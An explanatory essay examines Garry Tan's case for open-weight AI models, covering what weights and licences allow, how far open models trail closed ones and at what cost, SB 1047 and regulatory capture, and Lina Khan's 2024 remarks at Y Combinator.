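# Garry Tan's case for open-source and open-weight AI models

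## What are open-weight models, and who is Garry Tan?

Garry Tan is the president and chief executive of Y Combinator (YC), a San Francisco startup accelerator that invests a modest sum in very young companies and coaches their founders for a few months. He is also a prominent American advocate of AI models that anyone can download and run. Since 2024 he has argued that such models keep startups independent and markets competitive, and that rules restricting them would mostly protect the largest companies. By 2026 much of the argument was about Chinese models, because they had become the best models available to download.

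### Weights, and what a downloaded copy allows

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers. Training starts with numbers that produce gibberish and adjusts them, over trillions of words of text, until the model predicts well what comes next. Further training turns it into something that answers questions or writes code. The finished numbers are called weights. A fairly short program uses them to turn the user's text into a reply, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, or parameters, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. At one byte each, they would fit on an ordinary external hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes a lot of specialised hardware.

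The developer of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, keeps the weights, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them. Customers use a closed model through an API, a paid interface that lets their software send text to the developer's machines and get text back. A model can also start closed and become open. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot put its next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. The weights then appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) says this made the model available for independent deployment.

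A startup with its own copy of a model can choose where to run it. It can buy hardware, rent chips from any cloud company, or pay one of the competing firms that host the same model. It can also process a hospital's records, for example, without sending them to the model's developer.

It can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing the training on its own examples (say, several thousand insurance claims with the correct decision attached) until a small, cheap model does one job well. Some closed developers have sold fine-tuning as a service, but the tuned weights stay on the developer's machines, and customers lose access to them when they leave.

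The startup can also keep using an open-weight model it has downloaded, even if the developer withdraws the model, raises prices or goes bankrupt. When the developer of a closed model retires it, every product built on that model has to move, on the developer's timetable, to a successor that behaves somewhat differently.

Running a model takes work, though. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, includes a survey of developers. Their most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure, which 27% named. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tooling. Models that fit on modest hardware are also less capable. The best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a leading index, and the best that fits on a single graphics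 chip scored 23 points below it.

### Open-weight and open-source

Most of these models are not strictly "open source", though people often call them all that. Lambert (2026), a researcher who has helped build several such models, explains the difference in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard. By his definitions, an open-weight model comes with its trained weights, while an open-source model also comes with the training data and code, so that others can replicate, modify or study it.

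The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has kept the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. It asks for the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not insist on the data themselves. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none shipped this data recipe. (Mozilla prints the ten points of the older software definition beside its result, and those do not mention training data at all. The requirement comes from the 2024 text.)

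Some models are fully open. Lambert lists Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, and Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Nvidia's Nemotron models are in between, with much but not all of their data public. People seldom mean any of these models when they talk about catching up with the leading closed ones.

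For a startup that wants to run, adapt and keep a model, the weights are enough. What it cannot do with weights alone is find out what the model learned from, or rebuild it without some part of the data. The licence may matter more in practice. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen come under permissive licences that let anyone use, modify and sell them. Others carry conditions, which Lambert sorts by type:

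- Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and take in more than $20 million.
- Llama 4, from Meta, obliges users to display "Built with Llama".
- The terms of Google's first three Gemma generations let Google restrict use remotely, which rather undercuts the idea that a downloaded model is the user's to keep. Gemma 4 dropped them for a permissive licence.

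A revenue threshold of $20 million leaves most young startups alone and catches the successful ones. Courts have hardly tested any of these terms.

Tan uses the term "open-source AI" loosely. He may mean downloadable weights or the software that people build around a model. In *Correcting the record for Continue and PearAI*, Tan (2024) wrote, "Open source is the life blood of tech startups," referring to ordinary program code.

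A few other terms recur in this debate. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time. Distillation means training one model on a more capable model's answers to a very large number of questions. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the model Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3*, and whether such copying is legitimate became a separate dispute in 2026. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. A typical case would be a licensing regime so expensive to comply with that an incumbent (a company already strong in the market) can afford it and a ten-person rival cannot. "Little tech" is what Tan and others call startups, as opposed to the largest technology companies.

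### Tan's career and tools

Tan trained as an engineer and worked at the data-analysis company Palantir before he co-founded Posterous, a blogging tool that went through YC in the summer of 2008. Users emailed a photo from an iPhone and got a blog. Twitter bought the company in 2012. Tan then co-founded the venture capital firm Initialized Capital with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, and took charge of YC in 2023.

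Unusually for an investor, Tan writes software. In *Garry Tan* (2026), CEOInterviews.AI's transcript of a conversation with the record producer Rick Rubin, he says he stopped in 2013 and started again in January 2026, and he credits Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with changing what one programmer could do. He has since built two free tools. GStack is a toolkit for writing software with AI coding agents, and by Tan's count 30,000 people used it every day. GBrain is a memory system for a personal AI agent. It connects to the owner's email, contacts and calendar, and Tan had it read eighteen years of his notes and messages and look up the people he had met.

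Tan promotes GBrain as an AI tool that its users own. He contrasts an AI that a corporation runs, and uses to watch its customers, with one where "you own the code. You own the data." Users do own the tool in this sense, but not yet the model it runs on. When Rubin asked whether such agents would still connect to ChatGPT or Anthropic, Tan said that for now he thought they would, and that he hoped people would be able to choose. The open-source projects he is proudest of grew out of work with a closed model, and he argues for open weights partly to make that dependence optional.

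### How Y Combinator makes money

YC receives about 80,000 applications a year and funds about 800 companies. Tan told Rubin that YC invests half a million dollars in each and ends up owning 7 to 10%. The percentage varies because the deal, which YC introduced in 2022, has two parts. YC pays $125,000 for a fixed 7%, and the other $375,000 converts into shares later, on the best terms the startup gives its next investors.

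At that rate YC puts out around $400 million a year, and it earns nothing until a company sells itself or lists on a stock exchange. Most startups never return much. A few return so much that the rest hardly matter, and YC's past investments include Airbnb, Coinbase and DoorDash. If a company reaches a value of $1 billion, an undiluted 7% is worth $70 million, or 140 of YC's half-million-dollar investments. (Later funding rounds shrink the share, so the real figure is lower.)

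Most of these companies now work on AI. At YC's Demo Day in September 2026, where the latest batch presented to investors, 149 of the 196 startups (76%) were in AI or machine learning. Nearly all of them must get a model from someone else. Using money they have just raised from investors, they pay either a closed developer for each use of its API or for the chips to run an open-weight model.

This gives Tan an unusually good view of what startups do with models and what they complain about. It also gives him a stake in the debate, because YC gains when its companies can buy AI cheaply from many suppliers. The companies benefit even if they never download an open model, because a credible alternative limits what a closed developer can charge. Lambert, who supports open models himself, lists the people who favour them and begins with investors who want to protect their portfolio companies,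 though he says the list is unordered.

In 2024 critics accused PearAI, a startup then in the YC programme, of mishandling its copy of Continue, an open-source coding assistant. Tan backed PearAI, but within days he apologised to Continue's founders, explaining that he had acted "out of instinct to defend YC companies" without knowing all the facts.

YC also lobbies on public policy. In 2023 it hired Luther Lowe to run this work, after he had spent years at the review site Yelp urging regulators to act against Google. YC has since lobbied in Washington and, in 2024, hosted Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission. YC's positions and Tan's overlap heavily, but a letter that YC signs is not a statement by Tan, and a guest speaking at a YC event does not represent the views of either.

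### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual way to measure the gap is to find the first closed model that reached an open-weight model's score on a test, then count the time between them. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December 2026, using an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newest closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

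Others have applied the same idea to narrower skills. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, collects several such estimates by the group. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well open-weight models carry out cyberattacks.

| Measure | Source | Date | Open models trail by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability (Artificial Analysis) | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |
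| Cyber capability | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Length of task a model can complete | Mozilla | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Cyber capability | AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| General capability (Epoch's index) | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |

The broad indexes put open models three or four months behind, and most of the specialised tests put them further back. This may be partly because developers can tune a model, knowingly or not, to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. It predates the current models, so the numbers are out of date, but the difference between the two kinds of test is worth remembering. Similarly,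 Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. He put it at least four months behind, with six as his best guess.

The gap also varies by task. In Mozilla's September comparison, Kimi K3 ranked above every closed model at building website interfaces, but Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a rating of professional knowledge work. On the usual Elo scale, a 92-point lead means experts would prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time.

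It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI found a narrower gap in cyber than the 6 to 10 months in its earlier internal tests. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones, and if both rates held, the lag would vanish in under a year. But Epoch AI's average lag grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in the first part of 2026. Raschka's longer series looks flat. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared. That lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and it has since risen from 64 days to 93. All of these estimates leave out models that closed developers have built but not yet released.

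The leading open-weight models are Chinese. They include Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In October, GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index, though it still trailed the leading closed models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model a customer picks, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The best American open-weight model in December was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka put 177 days behind the best closed models. An American startup that will not run a Chinese model, or whose customers will not let it, therefore uses a model about three months behind the best one it could download.

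## Why does Tan say startups need open models and that restrictions help incumbents?

Tan made this case before Chinese models led the open field, and most of it is about market power. In May 2024 he went to Washington with Lowe to meet members of Congress and White House officials, and while there he gave the talk transcribed in The Economic Club of Washington, D.C.'s *Executive Conversation* (2024). Twelve days later Tan (2024), in *Why YC went to DC*, set out what they had asked for. An undated later essay, Tan's *The New Octopus*, describes how the owners of phones, app stores and search engines shut startups out. With the 2026 conversation with Rubin added, the argument has five steps:

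1. Open models keep prices down. If a few models dominate, Tan told the club, the result is "rent extraction": the seller charges what its power allows, whatever its costs.
2. A startup with its own model does not depend on a supplier. Tan regards language models as a platform that other companies build on, and the owner of a closed platform can favour its own products, as he said Microsoft did on Windows, or refuse access altogether.
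3. A startup that runs its own AI keeps its own data. Tan made this point to Rubin. It hardly figures in the 2024 texts.
4. More companies can therefore start and survive. Tan would rather have 10,000 companies worth a billion dollars each than 10 worth a trillion. (Both add up to $10 trillion, so his preference is about how many hands hold it.)
5. Rules that restrict open models undo the first four steps, and the sellers of closed models gain. Tan warned lawmakers not to "cave to Big Tech lobbying" and put "more power in fewer hands".

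The speaker's name is missing from the club's transcript just before the remark about rent extraction, but the remark is part of the reply to a question the moderator had asked Tan. In the same reply, he also says he has nightmares about a winner-take-all model.

SpaceX and Amazon, two of the good platforms Tan named at the club, sell to anyone, including rivals, but they don't give their technology away as developers of open-weight models do. SpaceX launches satellites for Astranis, a YC company that may compete with SpaceX's own Starlink, and Amazon's cloud business rents computers to anyone. A closed model sold on the same terms would meet most of Tan's concerns about competition, so open weights look more like insurance in case the terms get worse. In the June post, Tan asks how open AI should be but doesn't answer.

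### What the models cost

Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge more per token for the text the model returns (output) than for the text a customer sends (input).

Hugging Face's autumn report listed Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 at $50, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary. At those prices, a startup whose product generates 2 billion output tokens a month would pay $8,800 a month for GLM-5.2 or $100,000 for Fable 5. GLM-5.2 had beaten Fable 5 in a test of building a web page from a single request.

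*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* confirms the $4.40 price for GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's *Pricing* page lists the same price for the previous version, GLM-5.1. The $50 price is out of date, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $40 for the current model, down from $50 for Fable 5.1. GLM also has a newer version, and Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* shows one hosting firm charging $4.40 for it, or half that if the customer can wait up to a day for the results.

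| Model | Weights | Per million output tokens | 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, results within a day | open | $2.20 | $4,400 |
| GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 | open | $4.40 | $8,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | $40 | $80,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $50 | $100,000 |

YC's $500,000 would cover the Fable 5.2 bill for about six months and the $8,800 bill for nearly five years. Tan's first step looks very strong on list prices alone, but those prices leave out a lot.

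Models differ in how many tokens they use per task. ZURB, a design firm, reported that GLM used about 43,000, while Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, used about 14,000. Although Grok charged more per token, closed models still matched or beat GLM on the cost of a finished task. Fable 5.2 would need to use a ninth of GLM's tokens to match its cost per task, which seems unlikely. Cheaper closed models would need a much smaller reduction.

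Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) applies this idea to the whole market. Village, a software company, estimated what each model costs per task and identified the most capable one at each budget, from 1% of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-5 to three times that cost. An open-weight model was the most capable at 41% of budgets at the end of June 2026, but at only 3% by the end of October. Mozilla's September comparison was more favorable to open models, with the best one trailing the closed leader by three points at 60% of the price. But Mozilla used list prices, and cost per task is closer to what a startup pays. A share that fell this quickly can presumably also recover, but by Village's estimates, a startup choosing purely on value in late October would nearly always have picked a closed model.

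The quality gap between open and closed models depends on the task. Hugging Face's report, as summarised in AI Founders' *Open Models Now Match the Frontier on Code* (2026), puts open models one point behind Claude Fable 5 on coding and 50 points behind GPT-6 Astra on science. A startup that writes billing software therefore gives up very little by using an open model, while one that analyses laboratory results might give up most of its product.

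The $4.40 price covers hosting on someone else's machines. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each the weights take up 753 gigabytes and fit on a server with eight large AI chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour (an illustrative price), the server costs about $17,500 a month whether it is busy or idle, which is about twice the $8,800 bill. Hosting firms can charge less because they share the same chips among many customers, so a startup with modest traffic usually pays more to run the model itself.

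Anthropic's price drop from $50 to $40 is what one would expect if open models were also holding down the prices of closed models, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google too.

### Depending on a supplier

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals anywhere from accessing Anthropic's most advanced models, as Lambert and Xu (2026) describe in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. Anthropic withdrew two models, including Claude Fable 5, and apologised to customers for the disruption. Access returned on 1 July.

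For nineteen days, a startup that had built its product on Fable 5 could not buy access to it. A startup running downloaded weights would have been unaffected. This supports Tan's second step, although he worried about suppliers abusing their position, and his 2024 texts don't discuss a case like this one, where the supplier wanted to keep selling. Customers could also switch to a weaker Claude model or another company's model, though they would have to retest everything, so having several closed suppliers gives a startup some of the same protection.

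Use of the most popular open-weight models rose by more than 90% that month, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, which takes the figure from Mozilla. The withdrawal may not have caused the rise, because GLM-5.2 came out at about the same time and a good new model draws users on its own.

Governments can act against open models as well. Washington debated a ban on them in the summer of 2026, and YC signed a letter warning that a ban on Chinese ones would hand the market to Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*. A company with American customers would still have its copy of a banned model, but the legal risk could make that copy useless.

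The independence also has a time limit. *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, points out that a company that downloads a Chinese model controls only that version. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, products built on their models would keep working but slowly fall behind. The paper cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models. Open models are already about three months behind the best closed ones. A startup could probably manage without newer models for a while, but I would be surprised if many could for two years.

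A supplier can also become a competitor. *The New Octopus* gives the example of Beeper, a YC startup whose app let other phones join Apple's iMessage conversations until Apple cut it off in December 2023. The nearest equivalent in AI is coding assistants. Cursor and Anthropic both sell one, and Cursor also offers Anthropic's models. In March 2026 Cursor launched its own model, Composer 2, and within hours a developer found that it was built on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5. Tunguz (2026), in *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative*, takes this as proof that open source lets startups compete with incumbents. He also claims that Composer came close to the best models at one-eighth of the price, but his footnote compares the input prices of Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus and gives no price for Composer. The case still shows a company using open weights to rely less on a supplier that competes with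 it.

Tan's third step, control of data, holds only for startups that run the model on machines they control. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, with exceptions for some businesses. Sending the same data to the developer of an open model may be no safer. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos said that unidentified parties had accessed confidential data sent to MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, in some cases after users had asked it to store nothing. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page reports this, citing Reuters. So the startup in the price example will struggle to get both the $8,800 bill and full control of its data. It can at least choose a host it trusts, which it couldn't do with a model that only one company sells.

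### Llama and Meta

When Tan first backed open models, the leading ones were American. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and published a *Statement of Support for Meta's Open Approach to Today's AI* (Meta, 2023). Tan signed it, as did YC's founders Paul Graham and Jessica Livingston. The three-sentence statement ends with a prediction that opening "today's Llama models" will let everyone benefit. There is little other record of Tan's position on Llama.

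Meta had its own reasons for making Llama open. In an essay that Gruber (2024) quotes, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta needed Llama to grow into a full ecosystem of tools to avoid being locked into someone else's closed one. This is the second step of Tan's argument, made here by the head of one of the largest companies in the world. Newton, in *Meta's radical plan for AI is Mark Zuckerberg's love letter*, called Llama 3.1 an effort to shape the industry in Meta's favour. The earlier Llama 2 licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, a clause that Fortune (2023) described as a move to lock out rivals.

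According to Tunguz, Meta turned to closed development in 2025. AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026), a study that Nvidia supported, still lists Meta among the largest contributors on Hugging Face in the first half of 2026, though activity there includes many small models and tools. Meta's newer flagship models, called Muse, have not restored its old position, since the best American open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison comes from Amazon.

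Critics of Tan's argument can fairly say that Llama came from a large company, so open models are hardly a way for small companies to compete with large ones. In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in an email to the board that it release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A free model hurts startups that want to sell models but helps those that build on them, and YC funds far more of the second kind.

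### How a rule could favour incumbents

In *The New Octopus*, Tan describes a railroad that captured California's politics around 1900, and asks governments to keep open-source competition alive "rather than letting it be regulated away", though he does not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in these texts. At the Economic Club, he said that regulation was probably necessary and that much of President Biden's executive order on AI was on the right track, but he worried about "some of the bills that we're seeing out of California", including from San Francisco.

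He almost certainly meant SB 1047, a bill by San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care that it would not cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparably severe harm.

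Under the bill, an open model's developer had a duty of care that extended to copies other people had modified. The original developer stayed responsible for a copy unless someone spent more than $10 million fine-tuning it, in which case that person became the responsible developer. This duty is harder to meet for a developer that publishes its weights, because it can't watch how people use the model or cut off abusers as a closed developer can. Its lawyers might well advise against publishing, and startups would then lose access to the model even though the bill didn't ban it.

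YC and a group of AI startups objected to the bill in a June 2024 letter. They argued that the law should hold people who misuse a model responsible, and that the shutdown requirement could amount to a ban on open-source AI because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener largely resolved the shutdown objection by limiting the requirement to copies under the developer's control. The objection about misuse still applied, though less strongly, because developers still had to guard against misuse by others under the final bill.

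Compliance costs are the more familiar way for a rule to favour incumbents. Suppose audits and lawyers cost $2 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but a startup with only YC's $500,000 could not afford it. SB 1047 would not have imposed these costs on that startup, however, because the startup could not have reached the bill's threshold of $100 million in training costs. Even Llama 3.1, the largest open model of that summer, was below the bill's computing threshold, at roughly 4 × 10^25 operations.

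Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm allied with Tan, countered in a Wall Street Journal op-ed that such requirements begin to apply just when an open model becomes a competitive threat. That is a reasonable worry about any fixed threshold, since useful models keep getting bigger. But the bill would then harm startups only indirectly, to the extent that it led Meta or another large developer to stop publishing its models. Meta turned to closed development anyway, after the bill was vetoed.

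The last mechanism is lobbying. Ramaswamy, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, accused the big companies of using forums in Congress in late 2023 to push for licences that would shut out competitors. Two quotes in Fortune (2023) give this suspicion some support. An OpenAI leader explained why the company had stopped sharing its methods: "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Altman told lawmakers that OpenAI did not want to slow down startups or open source, but still needed them "to comply with things". SB 1047 is a poor example of capture, though, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Under Tan's theory, all the large closed developers should have supported the bill, but only Anthropic did, cautiously and after amendments.

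### What investors stand to gain

People who distrust Tan's argument often point to YC's stake in startups that buy AI. Tan is open about this in his 2024 post. He writes on behalf of YC's founders, and in the same list he asks for antitrust action and an end to noncompete agreements, which would also help them.

Venture capital as a whole has invested on both sides of this debate. OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of the venture dollars committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*, and good free models threaten those investments. Tan told the Economic Club that OpenAI had started as a YC spin-out and that YC alumni had founded Anthropic.

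An investor in Tan's position gains from cheap AI whoever supplies it, so a price war between closed developers would help him nearly as much as open models. His interest as an investor therefore explains his support for competition better than his support for open weights. It also gives him a reason to play down harms to people outside the market, and arguments about competition can't establish how large those harms are.

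## What did Lina Khan say at Y Combinator in 2024, and how far does Tan agree with her?

On 25 July 2024 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), spoke in favour of open-weight models at a YC event in San Francisco attended by about 200 founders. Meta had released Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, two days earlier. The FTC enforces American competition law alongside the Justice Department. The other speakers included Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division; Scott Wiener, author of SB 1047, a bill YC was fighting at the time; and Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who opposed the bill.

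### Khan's earlier appearances with YC

Khan had already talked with Tan on stage at YC's office in November 2023, during her first trip to Silicon Valley as FTC chair. Y Combinator's *FTC Chair Lina Khan on AI regulation, startup acquisitions, and more* (2023) lists the topics in its title and a "level playing field" for future startups. Hu and Bensinger of Reuters described the trip as an attempt to reverse her reputation as a scourge of Big Tech. At YC she said that a handful of companies might already control the critical inputs to AI, and that the FTC was looking at chips, cloud computing and data.

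In February 2024 YC and the investment firm Bloomberg Beta hosted RemedyFest, a Washington conference on what governments can do about dominant technology companies. Khan (2024), in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*, cited two precedents. A 1956 settlement left the telephone company AT&T intact but made it license its existing patents for free, and young, small companies built on them. The government's 1998 lawsuit against Microsoft stopped it from closing off the web, which in her account left room for Google to grow. She also said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Startups had told her they feared that using AI models might expose their commercial secrets to the companies selling the models. Tan made a similar point about data to Rubin two years later.

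### Khan's case for "open-weights" models

In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), delivered in San Francisco, Khan praised open-source software in general before turning to AI. Linux, a free operating system, runs the New York Stock Exchange and the particle accelerators at CERN, and she thought some of YC's most successful companies might never have existed without open-source software. But she said the definition of open source "does not translate neatly to AI", so the FTC uses the phrase "open-weights models" for any model whose weights are publicly available. Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024), published that evening, said such models disclose what they picked up in training, but weights alone don't disclose this in readable form.

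Her economic argument starts from the resources needed to build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other companies base their products. Building one takes scarce engineers, expensive computing and a lot of data. The largest technology companies have a head start on all three, and a company that controls these resources can shut out rivals that lack them.

With an open-weight model, another company has already paid for the training. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, that training would cost $93 million, or 186 times the $500,000 YC invests in a startup. A founder could download the model for free and spend YC's money on a product. Khan said investors' money would go further too, because they could fund new uses of models instead of starting "at square one with model development".

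Khan expected this to increase competition across the whole "AI stack", from chips to finished products. That seems right for products but doubtful for chips, since free weights don't make chips cheaper and may well increase demand for them.

Khan also argued that a startup using such a model is safer from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers". Her example was a model's owner suddenly charging much more for API access. She had used almost the same words at RemedyFest about app stores, which can charge hefty fees, hide an app from users, copy it, or end a developer's business without notice. Tan makes the same comparison in *The New Octopus*. The complaint about AI models was mostly a forecast in July 2024, without the years of cases that supported the one about app stores.

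Open weights protect startups less from cloud companies, because a startup that doesn't buy hardware still has to rent it. The FTC had opened an inquiry early that year into partnerships between the big cloud companies and AI developers, which suggests that Khan didn't expect open weights to solve this problem on their own.

### Her three cautions

Khan warned about companies that use openness to attract developers and grow quickly, then "flip the switch" and become closed once users can't easily leave. Her example was Meta, which had just released Llama 3.1. The FTC was suing Meta partly because it had let outside developers build apps that worked with Facebook, then cut off the apps that competed with it.

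Meta did later turn to closed development, but the comparison with Facebook is imperfect. A downloaded copy of Llama keeps running, unlike the apps that stopped working when Facebook withdrew access to its API. Meta also made the change without first dominating the market for models, so it had no captive users to exploit. Developers lost access to the next version, a slower and smaller harm than the one Khan described.

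Khan's next concern was that a developer can publish weights under a licence that stops others from using them to compete seriously. Before Llama 3.1, for example, Meta forbade anyone to use Llama's outputs to improve a rival language model. It dropped that restriction the week of Khan's speech but kept its limit on very large companies.

Khan's last caution was about misuse. She said people were using AI to clone voices, defraud consumers, and make non-consensual sexual images of adults and children. "We are seeing this happen right now," she told the founders. She called for a clear-eyed view of the risk, but did not go on to propose any limit on publishing weights or say how much of this harm came from open models. She then moved on to noncompete agreements, which stop employees from joining or starting a rival company.

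### What Tan said about Khan, and why the alliance surprised people

Khan opened her speech by thanking Tan, whom she called "a fierce advocate for little tech companies". In his policy texts, Tan compliments her agency's work. His post of 3 June 2024 welcomed the FTC's recent ban on noncompete agreements as "common sense policy" and asked for more steps like it. (A federal judge in Texas struck the ban down that August, before it took effect.) When the moderator at the Economic Club of Washington, D.C. asked Tan whom he looked forward to seeing on his trip, he brought up RemedyFest and picked out two of its "highlight names", Senators Elizabeth Warren and J.D. Vance, but didn't mention Khan.

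Tan's later support is also for the policy rather than for Khan herself. In April 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that by failing to act against Google in 2012, the FTC had declared "open season" for dominant companies to favour their own products. That failure came long before Khan's time, but his complaint about weak enforcement fits her view of the agency's job. The next day Khan, who had left office, spoke at YC's Little Tech Competition Summit in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, her Republican successor as chair, was also on the programme.

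Even this much support for Khan was unusual among investors. Large technology companies are among the most likely buyers of startups, and Khan and Kanter made those sales harder. Semafor's *'You're welcome'* (2025) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla called Khan "not a rational human being" and that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, urged Kamala Harris to fire her if elected president. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* cites the years of facing Khan as a main reason so much of Silicon Valley backed Donald Trump in 2024.

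Much of the anger was about Figma, a design-software company that Adobe had agreed to buy for $20 billion. The deal collapsed in December 2023 under scrutiny from regulators in several countries. Kanter's division had handled the American investigation, though investors often blamed Khan. Figma listed its shares in the summer of 2025, and Kanter told its investors, "You're welcome." The market valued the company at about $68 billion at one point on the first day and about $44 billion a week or so later, both above Adobe's price.

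One successful company can't show that blocking sales helps startups in general, since others may have failed after losing a buyer. Jing writes in ProMarket that venture capitalists have the data to test for a systematic effect and should pay for the studies. Even without those studies, YC's willingness to work with Khan makes some financial sense. YC's returns depend on a few enormous successes, so it can lose a lot when a promising company sells early to a giant. But many of its ordinary companies would welcome such a sale.

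### Open models, open APIs and misuse

Tan and Khan agree on most of the competition agenda, including open models, freer movement of employees and action against platforms that favour their own products. In May 2024, Axios' *Startups and VCs step up their DC game* reported that YC wanted AI policy that "promotes open source and forces bigger firms to be interoperable". An interoperable product works with other companies' products, as email does. These requests are quite different, and Tan's Senate testimony is almost entirely about the second.

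Tan (2025), in *Testimony of Garry Tan*, asked Congress to make dominant companies provide open APIs, to require major platforms to interoperate, and to stop those companies from artificially favouring their own products. An API here means any technical gateway into another company's system, such as a phone's calls or messages, not only a paid connection to an AI model. He described a YC startup that could detect deepfake fraud, including fake calls aimed at elderly parents, but had to change its business because the dominant platforms refused it the access it needed. He also blamed Apple's control of its platform for the poor state of Siri.

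The written testimony never mentions open-weight or open-source models. A law based on it would let a startup's software read a phone's messages to catch scams, but wouldn't require AI developers to release the weights of closed models. If a closed AI developer became dominant, the law might stop it from cutting off a rival. That would give startups some of what they want from open weights, though they still wouldn't have their own copy of the model.

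Nobody in this alliance was asking the government to make companies publish their weights. The AT&T settlement that Khan praised in February comes closest to such a requirement, because it forced the company to share technology it owned, but she did not suggest repeating it for AI.

Tan wanted Congress to go further than existing law, and Khan's own example shows why. In January 2022, the judge in the FTC's case against Meta threw out the part about access for outside apps because Facebook had dropped its policy on that access in 2018. Meta won the rest of the case in November 2025.

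The clearest disagreement is about misuse. Khan told founders it was happening. Seven weeks earlier, Tan had written that worries about open-source technology reaching bad actors had "so far proven to be overblown". These statements could both be true if the harm was real but smaller than people had feared. At the Economic Club, Tan had accepted that AI probably brings risks of bioterrorism and cyberattack, but objected to laws built around a "sci-fi concern" that isn't yet present. Khan's examples, such as a parent wiring money to a scammer using a cloned voice, are already happening, so Tan's objection to speculative fears doesn't answer her.

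By 2025 Tan sounded more like Khan. In his testimony he called deepfake fraud "an urgent societal issue", though he didn't blame open models for it. Closed commercial services can clone voices too. He proposed giving startups access to the platforms so they could build defences. Khan's agency could also go after the fraudsters.

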